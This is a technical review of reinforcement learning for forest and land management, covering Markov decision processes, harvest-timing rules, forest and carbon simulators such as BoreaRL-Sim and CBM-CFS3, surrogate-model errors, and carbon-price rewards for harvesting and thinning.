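# Reinforcement learning for forest and land management: simulators, benchmarks and incomplete ecological rewards

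## Background: forest decisions, carbon and learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward. In forest and land management, the actions include thinning a stand (a patch of forest uniform enough to manage as one unit), planting, felling, and converting land to another use. Trees grow too slowly for the agent to practise on real ones, so it trains on a *simulator*, a computer model that predicts how the forest responds to each action. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that maps the observed state of the land to an action.

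The designers define the reward, which may be based on timber income, carbon uptake, or several things at once. A reward for carbon uptake can leave out frozen ground, water and wildlife, and an agent that maximises it may damage them or protect them by accident.

### Why forest decisions suit the method

Forest management decisions are sequential. Thinning this year determines which trees will be left to fell in thirty years, and a clear-cut rules out most other options for a generation. The outcomes are also uncertain. *Adaptive economic and ecological forest management under risk* (2015) includes unpredictable tree growth, rare catastrophes and swings in wood prices among the risks managers must plan for. Past experience is becoming a less reliable guide to some of these risks. According to *Integrating Wildfire Risk into Robust Forest Management Optimization* (2026), climate-driven changes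 in fire are making previously safe managed forests vulnerable.

The delay between actions and their effects is another difficulty. Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues (2025) present *BoreaRL*, a simulated northern forest for training agents, and point out that early management can determine what happens to frozen soil decades later. The agent has to work out which of many past actions caused the result, a problem called credit assignment.

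Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, argue that reinforcement learning suits these decisions because it deals directly with choosing actions in an uncertain and changing environment, needs no large body of historical data, and can train on the ecological models scientists already have. The reduced need for data is a smaller advantage than it sounds, because an agent may need millions of simulated steps, and the simulator must already contain whatever the agent would have learned about real forests from the data.

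### The older rule for when to fell

In 1849 the German forester Martin Faustmann addressed one such problem, the age at which an owner should fell a stand of even-aged trees. He compared the value that further growth would add with the cost of waiting (Ben Abdallah and Lasserre, 2016). That cost includes the money tied up in the standing trees and the use of the land, because each year of delay pushes back every later crop.

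Take a constant timber price p, a timber volume f(T) at age T, an interest rate r, and no planting costs. If the owner fells at age T, replants, and repeats this for ever, the bare land is worth

L = p·f(T) / (e^(rT) − 1)

and the best felling age is the one at which

p·f′(T) = r·p·f(T) + r·L.

The left side is the value of another year's growth, and the right side is a year's interest on the value of the trees plus a year's rent on the land.

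Faustmann's rule assumes that the owner knows future growth and prices. Economists have since relaxed this assumption, and some have added benefits other than timber, which tend to lengthen the rotation when they depend on standing trees. *Generalization of Faustmann's Formula for Stochastic Forest Growth and Prices* (Buongiorno, 2001) shows that the formula is the special case of a Markov decision process in which every change from one state to the next has probability one.

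### States, actions, rewards and policies

A Markov decision process is also the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. *Quick Start* (Chadès, Chapron and colleagues, 2014), a guide to software for solving such problems, lists the parts of the process. The *states* might be the age classes of a stand, and the *actions* might be waiting or felling. A *transition* function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. The *reward* is the number the agent receives at each step. Because the next state depends only on the present state and action, the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

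The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. The choice of γ matters a great deal in forestry, where rewards can be decades away. At a factor of 0.97 a year, a payment due in 80 years counts for about 9 percent of the same payment today. At 0.9, it counts for only about 0.02 percent.

The aim is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards. The *value* V(s) of a state is that sum for a decision maker who starts in state s and acts in the best way from then on. It satisfies

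V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s,a) · V(s′) ]

where R is the reward, P the transition probability, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the value of a stand is what the best action pays now, plus the discounted average value of whatever stand it leaves behind. No forester sees the full state of a forest (the temperature of the deep soil, for instance), so many models are *partially observable*: the agent receives an observation that may differ from the true state.

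When there are only a few states, a computer can solve these equations exactly, without learning. Real stands have far more states. If ten variables describe a stand and each can take ten levels, there are ten billion. Using fewer variables makes the problem smaller, but Tahvonen, Suominen and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing high-dimensional stochastic forestry via reinforcement learning*, found that models with only one or two dimensions lose a high fraction of the attainable economic output. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of states with a neural network, which can estimate a good action even for a state not encountered in training.

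In *Reinforcement Learning in Optimizing Forest Management*, Malo, Tahvonen and colleagues (2021) obtained a policy that gives a harvesting choice from any initial state of the forest. They found that the risk of natural disasters acts much like a higher interest rate and tends to shift the best regime from rotation forestry, which uses clear-cuts, to continuous cover, in which the owner harvests some trees but never all of them.

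### Carbon, albedo and permafrost

A forest's *carbon stock* is the amount of carbon it holds at one moment, often measured in kilograms per square metre. Its *yearly carbon change* is the amount it gains or loses over a year. Suppose an old stand holds 12 kilograms per square metre and gains 0.05 a year, while a young plantation holds 2 and gains 0.3. The old stand scores higher if the reward is based on stock, but the plantation scores higher if it is based on yearly change.

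Discounting makes the difference matter even over long periods. Without discounting, the yearly changes would add up to the final stock minus the initial one. With a yearly discount factor of 0.97, gaining one kilogram now and losing it in 50 years gives a total reward of about 0.78, although the forest ends with the same amount of carbon it began with. An agent that maximises discounted yearly change is therefore rewarded for taking up carbon early and penalised only lightly for losing it decades later.

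Forests also affect the climate in ways other than through carbon. *Albedo* is the share of sunlight that a surface reflects. Snow reflects most sunlight and dark conifers reflect much less, so a dense conifer stand on snowy ground can take up carbon but also absorb more heat. Dsouza and colleagues report that boreal forests, the belt of northern forest around the globe, hold an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the carbon on land. Much of that carbon lies in the soils of *permafrost*, ground that stays frozen for at least two years in a row. When those soils thaw, microbes break down the plant remains in them and release carbon dioxide and methane.

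Trees both cool and warm frozen ground, and these effects partly cancel. Conifers catch snow in their crowns, leaving less on the ground to insulate the soil, so the winter cold reaches deeper. This protects permafrost, but the dark crowns also absorb a lot of solar energy in summer, which can outweigh the winter benefit. Under broadleaved trees, deep snow keeps the soil warmer, but the bare branches let more sunlight reflect in spring. Carbon figures alone are not enough to determine the net effect at a given site.

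### When the reward leaves something out

*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the reward an agent maximises and the result its designers want. One common source is an *omitted outcome*, which is something people value that the reward does not measure. For example, permafrost is an omitted outcome if the reward counts carbon in trees and soil but ignores heat flowing into the ground. The omission does harm only when actions that raise the reward also make the omitted outcome worse.

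Total reward alone will not reveal this. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues trained an agent to set quotas in a simulated fishery simple enough that they could also calculate the optimal policy. Over 100 runs, the agent's total reward was indistinguishable from the optimum, but the agent kept the fish stock somewhat larger than the optimal policy did. This difference was harmless and arguably welcome, but someone who looked only at total reward would have missed it, just as they would have if the agent had kept the stock smaller.

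### A forest with three age classes

A textbook problem small enough to solve by hand shows the effect of leaving an outcome out of the reward. In *Markov Decision Process (MDP) Toolbox*, the manual for the free Python package pymdptoolbox, a forest is young, middle-aged or old, and each year the manager either waits or fells. If the manager waits, the forest moves up one class with probability 0.9 (an old forest stays old), and a fire returns it to the youngest class with probability 0.1. Felling always returns it to the youngest class. The reward for felling is 0 in the youngest class, 1 in the middle class and 2 in the oldest. The reward for waiting is 0 except in the oldest class, where it is 4 because the manager's first aim is to keep old forest for wildlife and making money comes second.

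Let the discount factor be 0.9, and write V₁, V₂ and V₃ for the values of the three classes. If the manager never fells,

V₁ = 0.9 × (0.1·V₁ + 0.9·V₂)

V₂ = 0.9 × (0.1·V₁ + 0.9·V₃)

V₃ = 4 + 0.9 × (0.1·V₁ + 0.9·V₃)

The best policy never fells. Its values for the youngest, middle and oldest classes are 26.2, 29.5 and 33.5, which match the output of pymdptoolbox's policy-iteration solver. No other policy does better, because felling even once lowers the total. In the oldest class, felling gives a reward of 2 and leaves a young forest worth 0.9 × 26.2 = 23.6, for a total of 25.6, compared with 33.5 for waiting. In the middle class, felling gives 24.6 and waiting gives 29.5.

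If the wildlife payment is 0 and nothing else changes, waiting in the oldest class earns nothing. The best policy is then to let the forest grow and fell it whenever it reaches the oldest class. The third equation becomes V₃ = 2 + 0.9·V₁, and the values drop to 5.3, 6.0 and 6.8.

| | Wildlife payment of 4 | Wildlife payment of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best action in the oldest class | Wait | Fell |
| Value of the young, middle and old forest | 26.2, 29.5, 33.5 | 5.3, 6.0, 6.8 |
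| Share of years that begin with old forest | 81% | 30% |

Chadès and colleagues calculated the shares in the last row for the same two policies. These shares understate the loss because, under the second policy, every old forest is cut in the year it is first counted as old.

The trees and fires are the same in both columns, and only the reward differs. Suppose that people still value the wildlife at 4 and the designers failed to include it. The felling policy never collects the wildlife reward, so by the full measure it is still worth only 5.3 from a young forest, whereas never felling would have been worth 26.2. Four-fifths of the value is lost, and the agent's own score does not show this because the policy is optimal for the reward the agent was given.

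Felling becomes the best choice in the oldest class once the reward for keeping it drops below about 0.81. Chadès and colleagues obtain the same switch with a reward of 0.4 and a discount factor of 0.95. The purpose of the reward doesn't affect the best policy. If the reward ignored wildlife but gave 1 a year for the carbon in old trees, the best policy would again be never to fell, and the wildlife would keep its habitat. A carbon reward can therefore harm or help an omitted outcome, depending on which actions it makes worthwhile.

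The model also includes Faustmann's problem. With no wildlife payment and no fire, the bare land is worth 5.98 if every old stand is felled and 4.74 if stands are felled in the middle age class, so the longer rotation is better. A yearly fire risk of 0.1 lowers the land's value under the longer rotation to 5.32, much as a higher interest rate would.

An agent that learns by trial and error may not find the best policy. The pymdptoolbox manual includes a sample run of Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, on the forest problem with the wildlife payment of 4 and a discount factor of 0.96. The run ends with a policy that fells both middle-aged and old forest, though never felling is far better. Its estimate for waiting in the oldest class is 2.9, less than the 4 received for a single year of waiting, so that action had probably been tried too few times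 for the estimate to be accurate. Chadès and colleagues ran the same method with a discount factor of 0.95 and found the policy of never felling. Poor training can therefore produce a bad policy even when the reward is good, and it needs a different fix from a bad reward.

The model of the forest can be wrong too. When Chadès and colleagues raised the fire probability from 0.1 to 0.8, the best policy changed to felling in the middle age class, since few stands would survive to grow old. A manager who still assumed 0.1 and never felled would get about 2.9 from a young forest, compared with 3.2 under the best policy. At the same discount factor of 0.95, leaving out the wildlife reduces the value by about four-fifths, while this very large error about fire reduces it by about a tenth. These proportions depend on the toy model's rewards, especially the wildlife reward, which is twice the best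 timber reward.

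## Forest and land simulators: what they compute and what they leave out

An agent trained in a simulator learns about real forests only to the extent that the simulator matches them. Most forest simulators were built for purposes other than training agents. Foresters wanted timber forecasts, governments had to report carbon, and climate scientists needed to know how land and air exchange heat and gases, so each group modelled the processes it cared about. A timber model does not simulate thawing, so an agent trained on it cannot learn to protect frozen soil.

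### The main kinds of simulator

The simplest simulators are growth equations that researchers fit to tree measurements from forest inventories. The equations predict growth and deaths over the next few years from the trees' current sizes and species. *Gap models* add competition for light and the effects of climate within small patches of forest. *DigiForest* (2026), a project on robots for forestry, used a gap model called ForClim without a learning agent. The researchers entered the diameter, species and health of the trees in a small patch at Stein am Rhein, drew up management strategies with the local forester, and simulated them.

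Carbon-budget models use timber volume to calculate where a forest's carbon goes. Kurz, Dymond and colleagues (2009) built the best known, Canada's CBM-CFS3, to meet the most detailed of the three levels of method in the guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The user supplies a curve of wood volume against age for each species and management regime. The model converts volume to carbon and moves it each year among *carbon pools*, the stores counted separately in carbon accounting, such as foliage, roots, standing dead trees and soil. For a fire or a clear-cut, a table gives the share of each pool that moves to another pool, to the air or to wood products.

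This design limits what an agent could learn from the model. According to Natural Resources Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Carbon Budget Model* (2022), warming speeds up decay in the model but does not directly change tree growth, and fires happen only when the user schedules them. Every stand has a single age and no location. An agent that thinned a stand in an unusual way would need a growth curve for the thinned stand, and the measurements to build one may not exist.

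Process-based models such as CLASSIC and CLM5 use weather data to calculate photosynthesis, snow, soil water and soil temperature in short time steps, so a warmer or drier year changes how the trees grow. Landscape models cover many stands at once and simulate how fire and insects spread between them. LANDIS-II groups trees by species and age in each grid cell, while iLand follows individual trees as they compete for light. iLand has 61 species-specific parameters and a built-in management module (*The ecological forecast limit revisited*, 2024).

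Bookkeeping models give each type of vegetation a typical carbon density and track the carbon in plants and soil after land use changes, for example from pasture to forest. *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution* (Young, Francon and colleagues, 2023) uses a bookkeeping model called BLUE, which has quarter-degree grid cells, about 28 kilometres across at the equator. The paper counts all the later emissions or uptake from a land-use change in the year of the change, so decades of carbon uptake by a new forest are counted in the year it is planted.

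| Kind of simulator | Main inputs | Time step | Main outputs | Cost of a run | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth model fitted to inventory data | Tree sizes, species, site quality | Often 1 to 10 years | Tree sizes, timber volume | Low | Usually soil carbon and heat; climates outside the data |
| Carbon budget (CBM-CFS3) | Volume-by-age curves, inventory, list of disturbances | 1 year | Carbon in living, dead and soil pools | Low | Peat, moss, direct effect of climate on growth |
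| Process-based (CLASSIC, CLM5) | Weather, carbon dioxide, soil and vegetation | Typically half an hour | Carbon, water and heat flows | High | Usually individual trees and stand-by-stand choices |
| Landscape (iLand, LANDIS-II) | Trees or age groups, climate, soil, disturbance settings | Varies by process, up to 10 years | Species, ages, disturbances, carbon | Rises with area and detail | Deep-soil heat, unless a module adds it |
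| Bookkeeping (BLUE) | Maps of land use and its changes | 1 year | Carbon flows from land-use change | Too high for repeated policy search | Weather, wildfire, reflected sunlight |
| BoreaRL-Sim | Stem density, conifer share, site settings | Half an hour | Carbon change, heat entering and leaving deep soil | Seconds per 50 years | Old frozen carbon, moss, a warming trend |
| Surrogate model | Runs of a slower simulator | Chosen by the designer | A few selected outputs | Costly to train, cheap to run | Reliable answers outside its training examples |

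Reinforcement learning studies have mostly used growth models, including those on which Malo et al. and Tahvonen et al. trained their harvesting agents. Dsouza et al. wrote a new simulator, BoreaRL-Sim, because they found that existing forest models were built for prediction rather than for finding policies. None of the earlier learning studies they review trained an agent on CBM-CFS3, CLASSIC, CLM5, iLand or LANDIS-II. BLUE is only indirectly linked to the field, because Young et al. used an evolutionary method and a surrogate of BLUE to search for land-use policies.

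### One simulated year in BoreaRL-Sim

BoreaRL-Sim advances one year for each decision. At the start of the year, the agent chooses one of 25 actions, each combining a change in stem density (−100, −50, 0, +50 or +100 stems per hectare) with a target share of conifers, set in steps of 25 percent. Planting adds seedlings, and thinning removes the oldest trees first. By default, most of the carbon in the thinned trees, typically 70 to 80 percent, moves into *harvested wood products*, felled timber whose carbon still counts as stored, and the rest counts as lost.

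The simulator then recalculates the stand's properties, including leaf area, albedo, resistance to wind, and how much snow and rain its crowns catch. A decision about trees changes soil temperature through these properties.

Next comes the weather. The simulator divides each of the 365 days into 48 half-hours, which gives 17,520 steps a year. At every step it updates the temperatures of the canopy, trunks, snowpack, surface soil and deep soil. All five follow the same principle:

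Cᵢ · dTᵢ/dt = Σ F_in,i − Σ F_out,i

Here Cᵢ is the heat capacity of part i, Tᵢ is its temperature, and the F terms are the heat flows in and out, in watts per square metre. A part warms when more heat enters than leaves. The canopy holds so little heat that the simulator sets the left side to zero and finds the leaf temperature at which the flows balance. Heat also flows between the deep soil and the permafrost below it. BoreaRL uses the yearly totals in each direction to calculate the *thaw reward*, its measure of permafrost protection.

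In the same half-hour, the simulator adds rain and meltwater to the soil, subtracts evaporation, and lets any water above the soil's capacity run off. It then calculates how much carbon the trees take up:

GPP = PAR_abs · LUE · f(VPD) · f(SWC)

GPP, gross primary production, is the carbon taken up by photosynthesis. PAR_abs is the usable sunlight the leaves absorb, and LUE, the light-use efficiency, is the carbon fixed per unit of that light. The two f factors reduce growth when the air is dry (VPD, the vapour pressure deficit) or the soil is short of water (SWC, the soil water content). More leaves absorb more light, so up to a point a denser stand gains carbon faster.

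Trees and soil microbes also release carbon through respiration, which rises with temperature:

R = R_base · Q₁₀^((T − T_ref)/10)

R_base is the respiration rate at a reference temperature T_ref, and Q₁₀ is the factor by which the rate grows for every 10 degrees of warming. BoreaRL-Sim draws Q₁₀ from the range 1.8 to 2.3, so soil that is 2 degrees warmer respires about 12 to 18 percent more. At the simulator's base rates for soil, the warmer soil releases an extra 0.05 to 0.11 kilograms of carbon per square metre each year, enough to cancel a slow-growing stand's yearly gain.

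During the summer steps, the simulator also checks for fire, which is more likely in drought and among conifers and releases carbon into the air. After the last half-hour step, it checks for an insect outbreak, which is more likely after a mild winter or in a dense stand. Trees killed by insects add their carbon to the soil. The simulator then applies ordinary tree deaths, adds natural seedlings and makes every tree a year older. It returns the year's heat totals and change in total carbon, and the agent chooses its next action.

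### What a training run costs

A 50-year episode takes 12 to 15 seconds on one processor core. Compiling the canopy calculation, which accounts for 60 to 70 percent of the physics computation, cuts this to 5 to 7 seconds. General training, in which each episode has a different site and weather, uses 6,000 episodes, or 300,000 simulated years. Dsouza and colleagues report that this takes 8 to 12 hours on a workstation, or one to two hours with 16 parallel workers, and costs about a dollar in the cloud.

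A full process-based model takes more computing time. One simulated year of the global model ORCHIDEE takes about 250 core-hours on a half-degree grid, according to *Machine learning emulators of dynamic global vegetation models* (Ke, Gui and colleagues, 2026). That grid has roughly 54,000 land cells, so each cell needs about 17 core-seconds per simulated year, compared with about 0.3 seconds for BoreaRL-Sim before compiling. At ORCHIDEE's rate, simulating one cell for 300,000 years would take one core about 58 days.

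That estimate is rough, and it leaves out the simulated centuries that such models need to bring their soils to a stable starting point. Still, a few dozen cores could finish the work in days. For a single stand, computing time is a smaller obstacle than the lack of a ready way for an agent to thin and plant in these models. Computing time becomes the deciding factor for whole landscapes, or when designers want to repeat training many times to test different rewards.

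### What BoreaRL-Sim leaves out

BoreaRL-Sim is fast because it simplifies the forest. It has only two tree types, conifer and deciduous, so it cannot distinguish spruce from pine. It tracks soil water in a single store, so it treats a wet surface over dry subsoil the same as the reverse. Carbon from dead trees goes straight into the soil carbon pool, so the simulator has no record of deadwood or the habitat it provides.

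The model simplifies frozen ground the most. It holds the boundary below the deep soil at one temperature, between about −5 and −1 °C, for the whole episode. Heat that crosses this boundary leaves the model, so a policy that sends heat downwards for 30 years does not warm the permafrost, although the soil just above it may warm. The published equations include snowmelt but not the melting of ground ice, and the five parts of the energy balance leave out the moss and peat that insulate much northern soil.

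BoreaRL-Sim's carbon equations also leave out the release of old permafrost carbon. They treat soil carbon as a single pool that decays faster when warm. Heat entering the permafrost lowers the thaw reward but releases no carbon from below. In a real forest, thaw could eventually reduce the carbon total as well, but an agent trained only on the simulator's carbon reward is never penalized for that loss.

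The climate does not appear to warm within an episode. At the start, the simulator draws a latitude, an average temperature and a seasonal swing, and daily weather then varies randomly around those values for 50 years. The dates on which growth starts and stops come from the same initial draw. One of the drawn settings is described as a "climate warming/cooling offset", but it stays fixed for the episode, and Dsouza and colleagues describe no trend. The agent therefore trains on many cold and less cold sites but never manages a site as it warms, which anyone who plants a northern forest today has to do.

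Fire is probably too rare as well. The listed base probability is 0.01 to 0.05 percent a year, before adjustments for drought and conifers. At those rates, the chance of a fire in 50 years is at most about 2.5 percent, so most training episodes would contain no fire.

Dsouza and colleagues say that BoreaRL-Sim would need careful calibration against field data and review by experts before it could be used for real planning. Its formulas are standard ones from larger land models, but tests of each formula elsewhere do not show that this combination predicts how thinning a particular stand will change its soil.

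### Surrogate models

When a simulator is too slow for an agent, designers can train a *surrogate model*, a fast approximation learned from the simulator's inputs and outputs. Building a surrogate may take a lot of computing, but it usually runs orders of magnitude faster than the original, according to *Advances in Land Surface Model-based Forecasting* (2024). The surrogate can also introduce errors of its own, in addition to the simulator's errors in representing the forest.

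Ke and colleagues measured that second layer for surrogates of 19 global land models, using two years held out of training. For the whole globe, the surrogates reproduced monthly departures from normal land carbon flux well, with a median R² of 0.81 (1 would be a perfect match). For single grid cells, the median was 0.30. Errors in different places partly cancel in a global total, which does not help a manager responsible for one forest.

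The surrogate also underestimated extremes. The worst 1 percent of monthly departures from normal, when land takes up unusually little carbon or releases it, were too small by a median of 37 percent. An agent trained on such a surrogate would face weaker droughts than in the original model, and would have less reason to avoid a stand that grows well in ordinary years but fails in bad ones.

Errors build up when a surrogate uses its own past predictions as inputs. In the second test year, the median R² for grid cells was 0.22 when the surrogates ran on their own output and 0.51 when Ke and colleagues gave them the original models' past values. A BoreaRL episode lasts 25 times as long as that test.

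A changed climate causes larger failures in surrogates. In *Tabular Foundation Models as Emulators for Forecasting Terrestrial Ecosystem Dynamics*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three surrogates of the Ecosystem Demography (ED) model, which follows forests by the size and age of their trees. All three learned only from present-day conditions. The team then tested them on ED runs to 2060 in six forest regions, none of them boreal.

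| Average change in above-ground living carbon, 2020 to 2060 (kg per square metre) | Low emissions | High emissions |
|---|---|---|
| ED, the original simulator | +1.4 | +2.3 |
| TabPFN-3.5, a general model for tables of data | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| DeepED with a recurrent network | −0.9 | −3.2 |
| DeepED with a transformer network | −0.4 | −2.7 |

Two of the surrogates got the direction of change wrong. The recurrent version of DeepED had the smallest biomass error of the three under present-day conditions and the largest under high emissions, where its error was 12 times its present-day value. Part of the increase may come from the weather data, because the future runs used a climate model and the present-day runs used observations. Getting the direction wrong would still be serious for an agent, which might fell a stand because the surrogate predicts it will lose carbon when the original simulator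 predicts a gain.

Even if the climate does not change, an agent can take a surrogate outside its training range by choosing actions that are rare in the training examples.

### How a policy exploits simulator error

Suppose a simulator estimates the long-run value of each action a as

Q̂(a) = Q(a) + e(a)

where Q(a) is the true value and e(a) is the simulator's error. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, and an action is more likely to come out on top if its error is in its favour. Imagine that all 25 actions in BoreaRL were equally good and that the errors were independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The winning action would look about 0.2 better than it really is. Nothing in training separates such a gain from a real one.

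Errors in real simulators are seldom independent, which makes the problem worse. If a simulator overestimates the value of dense conifers this year, it will probably do so next year too, and the agent can collect the same false gain 50 times. An agent might exploit two features of BoreaRL-Sim. Fire is so rare that a dense conifer stand keeps its carbon more reliably than it would in a fire-prone region. The description of wood products gives no decay rate, so carbon moved into them seems to stay there permanently, which would make thinning look better than it is. Dsouza and colleagues do not report whether their agents benefit from either feature, or whether the learned policies keep their advantage in another simulator.

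An omission in the simulator can also make the reward incomplete. BoreaRL-Sim does not model old permafrost carbon, so its carbon reward cannot count the loss of that carbon.

A simulator that overstates soil carbon by the same amount under every action still ranks the actions correctly, but errors that differ between actions can change the ranking. A search over thousands of policies is likely to select policies that score well because of these errors. The problem was milder in *DigiForest*, where researchers and a forester compared a few strategies that a person had reasons to propose before the simulator scored them.

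### What calibration and model comparison can detect

Calibration adjusts a simulator's parameters until its output matches measurements. A separate set of measurements can then test the result. *Evaluation of simulated estimates of forest ecosystem carbon stocks* (Shaw, Hilger and colleagues, 2014) reports an unusually thorough test of this kind. It compared CBM-CFS3 with 696 plots from Canada's National Forest Inventory without adjusting the model to fit them. The model's average error for total carbon was 1.9 tonnes per hectare, too small to distinguish from zero. The correlation across plots was only 0.54, so the model accounted for about 29 percent of the variation among plots. Soil contributed a large share of the error.

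The average result supports using CBM-CFS3 for national reports, as Shaw and colleagues intended, but gives much less support for an agent using it to choose what to do with one stand. The match for living trees was good partly because the researchers gave each plot the available growth curve closest to its measured timber volume. They left out 140 plots on organic soils, including frozen ones, because the model covers only upland forest, so they did not test it on the soils where permafrost carbon matters most.

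An agent also needs a simulator that predicts change correctly. Shaw and colleagues compared carbon stocks at one point in time, and a model can match those stocks but mispredict the effects of thinning. If its growth and decay rates are both too high, for example, the two errors can cancel in the comparison, then stop cancelling when a policy alters only one of the rates.

Comparing several models can expose errors without new field data. The 19 models that Ke and colleagues imitated all showed a weaker global land sink in 2023 than in 2022, but their yearly totals varied between models with a standard deviation of more than a billion tonnes of carbon, so at least some of them must be wrong. Comparing copies of one surrogate can do the same. When Wang and colleagues trained the recurrent DeepED from different random starting points, its biomass errors ranged only from 0.515 to 0.529 kilograms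 per square metre in the present climate, but from 3.7 to 9.6 under high emissions. A designer could treat such a spread as a warning that a policy has left the conditions the surrogate was trained on.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because they can omit the same process. Neither the public version of CBM-CFS3 nor BoreaRL-Sim includes moss, so comparing them would not show how moss affects the soil; that requires measurements. The most useful measurements for testing BoreaRL-Sim would be soil temperatures in neighbouring stands that differ in density or conifer share, taken deep enough to check whether the simulator predicts the difference between the stands.

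## Harvest timing and thinning when carbon has a price

A carbon price is a direct way to include the climate in a harvesting agent's reward. The forest owner earns a fixed sum for each tonne of carbon dioxide the stand takes up and pays the same sum for each tonne it releases, and the agent maximises the combined income from carbon and timber. The reward has no term for the habitat in dead trees or for the mix of species. Studies that also track those two outcomes can therefore show whether maximising this income damages them.

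### The stand as a learning problem

In the Finnish studies that make up much of this work, the state of a stand is a count of its trees per hectare by species, size and, in the more detailed models, age. At each step the agent leaves the stand alone, thins it or clear-cuts it. If it thins, it also decides how much of each species and size to take.

*Economic optimization of boreal Norway spruce forest management with coarse woody debris* (Gnista, 2024) models a spruce stand in central Finland in five-year steps. After each harvest decision, a growth model calculates how many of the remaining trees die, how much the survivors thicken and how many seedlings come up, all of which depend on how crowded the stand is. The stand is replanted after every clear-cut. Each harvest has a fixed cost for planning and moving machines to the site, so cutting a few trees every five years seldom pays.

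The rotation length is not fixed, and the agent can arrive at either continuous cover or rotation forestry. Older studies often assumed one of these systems and optimised only within it.

The Finnish agents learn by an *actor-critic* method. The actor proposes a harvest, and the critic estimates the discounted future reward from a given stand. After each step, the training program adds the reward received to the critic's estimate for the resulting stand and compares the total with the critic's estimate for the previous stand. The program uses the difference to correct the critic, and if the total is higher, it also makes that harvest more likely in similar stands.

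### One year of the carbon-price reward

Assmuth (2020), in *Economics of carbon storage in heterogeneous forests*, gives a compact form of the reward. For a step of one year it is

R_t = π_t + p_c · k · [ V_(t+1) − V_t + (1 − α)·H_t ]

Here π_t is timber income minus the costs of harvesting and replanting, p_c is the price of a tonne of carbon dioxide, and k is the number of tonnes of carbon dioxide stored in a cubic metre of wood. V_t is the volume of wood standing at the start of the year, and H_t is the volume felled at the end of it. The bracket is the change in standing volume plus the part of the felled volume that counts as still stored.

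The factor α accounts for the carbon that wood products release after harvest. If products decay at a rate g per year, they release a share g·e^(−gt) of their original carbon in year t. Discounting each release at the interest rate r and adding them gives α = g/(g + r). Wood that loses half its carbon in ten years has a g of about 0.07, so at 3 percent interest α is about 0.7. The owner pays for about 70 percent of the felled carbon at harvest and nothing afterwards.

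Suppose a hectare holds 200 cubic metres of spruce and grows by 6 during the year. Each cubic metre holds 0.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide and sells for 40 euros, net of cutting costs. Each harvest also has a fixed cost of 500 euros, and replanting costs 1,000. At a carbon price of 40 euros per tonne, waiting a year earns 6 × 0.7 × 40 = 168 euros. Thinning 50 cubic metres earns 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 euros from timber and the same 168 euros for growth. Subtracting a charge for 70% of the felled carbon, 0.7 × 50 × 0.7 × 40 = 980 euros, leaves 688 euros.

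| Carbon price (euros per tonne) | Wait | Thin 50 cubic metres | Clear-cut and replant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,500 | 6,740 |
| 40 | 168 | 688 | 2,870 |
| 100 | 420 | −530 | −2,934 |

These rewards cover a single year. A clear-cut pays best that year at a price of 40 euros, but it leaves bare land that will earn nothing from timber for decades.

In this example, the carbon charge on a felled tree exceeds its timber income once the carbon price passes about 82 euros. If all the carbon counted as released at harvest, the threshold would be 57 euros, close to the roughly 60 euros Assmuth found under that assumption. Above the threshold, felling a tree loses money, but Assmuth found that some thinning can still be worthwhile because it makes room for new growth that earns carbon income.

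Gnista's reward has the same structure but includes more carbon pools. It counts whole trees, including roots and branches, and adds the carbon that litter and logging residues bring to the soil. The soil-carbon model Yasso07 calculates how quickly the soil releases that carbon. As with wood products, the owner pays for the discounted future release as soon as the litter or residue reaches the ground.

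Charging in advance keeps the learning problem small, because the state does not need to include old litter or furniture. It also assumes that later management does not change the rate of decay. In a forest where thinning warms the soil, that assumption would fail, and the reward would not penalize the extra carbon release.

### From early Q-learning to individual trees

Researchers applied reinforcement learning to harvest decisions well before they added carbon to the problem. *Impact of climate change uncertainty on optimal forest management policies* (Backéus, Eriksson and Garcia, 2005) trained an agent on GAYA, a Swedish stand simulator. The agent managed fictional stands of pine, spruce and birch for 20 five-year periods, and its reward was timber income minus costs. For each species, it could do nothing, remove 20 percent, remove 30 percent, or clear-fell. Training used 50,000 simulated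 histories and took a few minutes.

In the stand with three species, the learned policy earned an average of 11,515 Swedish kronor across uncertain climates, while the best fixed plan earned 8,644. Most of that gain arose because the agent could treat the species separately, while the search for a fixed plan had to apply the same action to all of them. Training on uncertain climates added only about 3 percent, since an agent trained on the average climate alone earned 11,189.

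Malo and colleagues (2021) gave the agent a much wider choice by letting it set the thinning intensity for each species and size class. Their model included mixed species, trees of many sizes, random growth and random disasters. For versions without randomness, the agent reproduced solutions that slower methods had already found. This check is useful because a poor policy could otherwise be the result of poor training. According to Back (2022) in *AI for Optimal and Sustainable Forest Management*, those older methods take days or even weeks unless researchers simplify the problem.

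Random growth made the species mix more diverse, but the agent's harvest choices stayed close to what they would have been with constant average regeneration. Backéus and colleagues similarly found a small gain from planning for an uncertain climate. Disasters, rather than random growth, moved the policy towards continuous cover.

The 2021 model sorted trees into size classes and moved a share of each class into a larger one at every step. In 2022, Tahvonen and colleagues replaced it with one that also tracks age and added random timber prices. In their comparison, size-class models overestimated profit, shifted the timing of harvests, including the rotation age, and weakened the effects of randomness.

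One likely cause is that some trees in a size-class model grow impossibly fast. Assmuth's version has 12 classes, each 5 centimetres wide, and five-year time steps. A few trees can move up a class at every step and gain 55 centimetres in diameter in 55 years. An agent that harvests the largest trees first will collect timber from these fast-growing trees.

### What the price does to rotations

A higher carbon price usually delays harvesting. In Assmuth's simplest spruce model, with 3 percent interest and products that lose half their carbon in ten years, the best age for a first thinning is 26 years and the best rotation is 109 years when carbon has no price. At 25 euros a tonne, these rise to 28 and 204 years. At 150 euros, the best age for a first thinning is 35 years, and the owner never clear-cuts.

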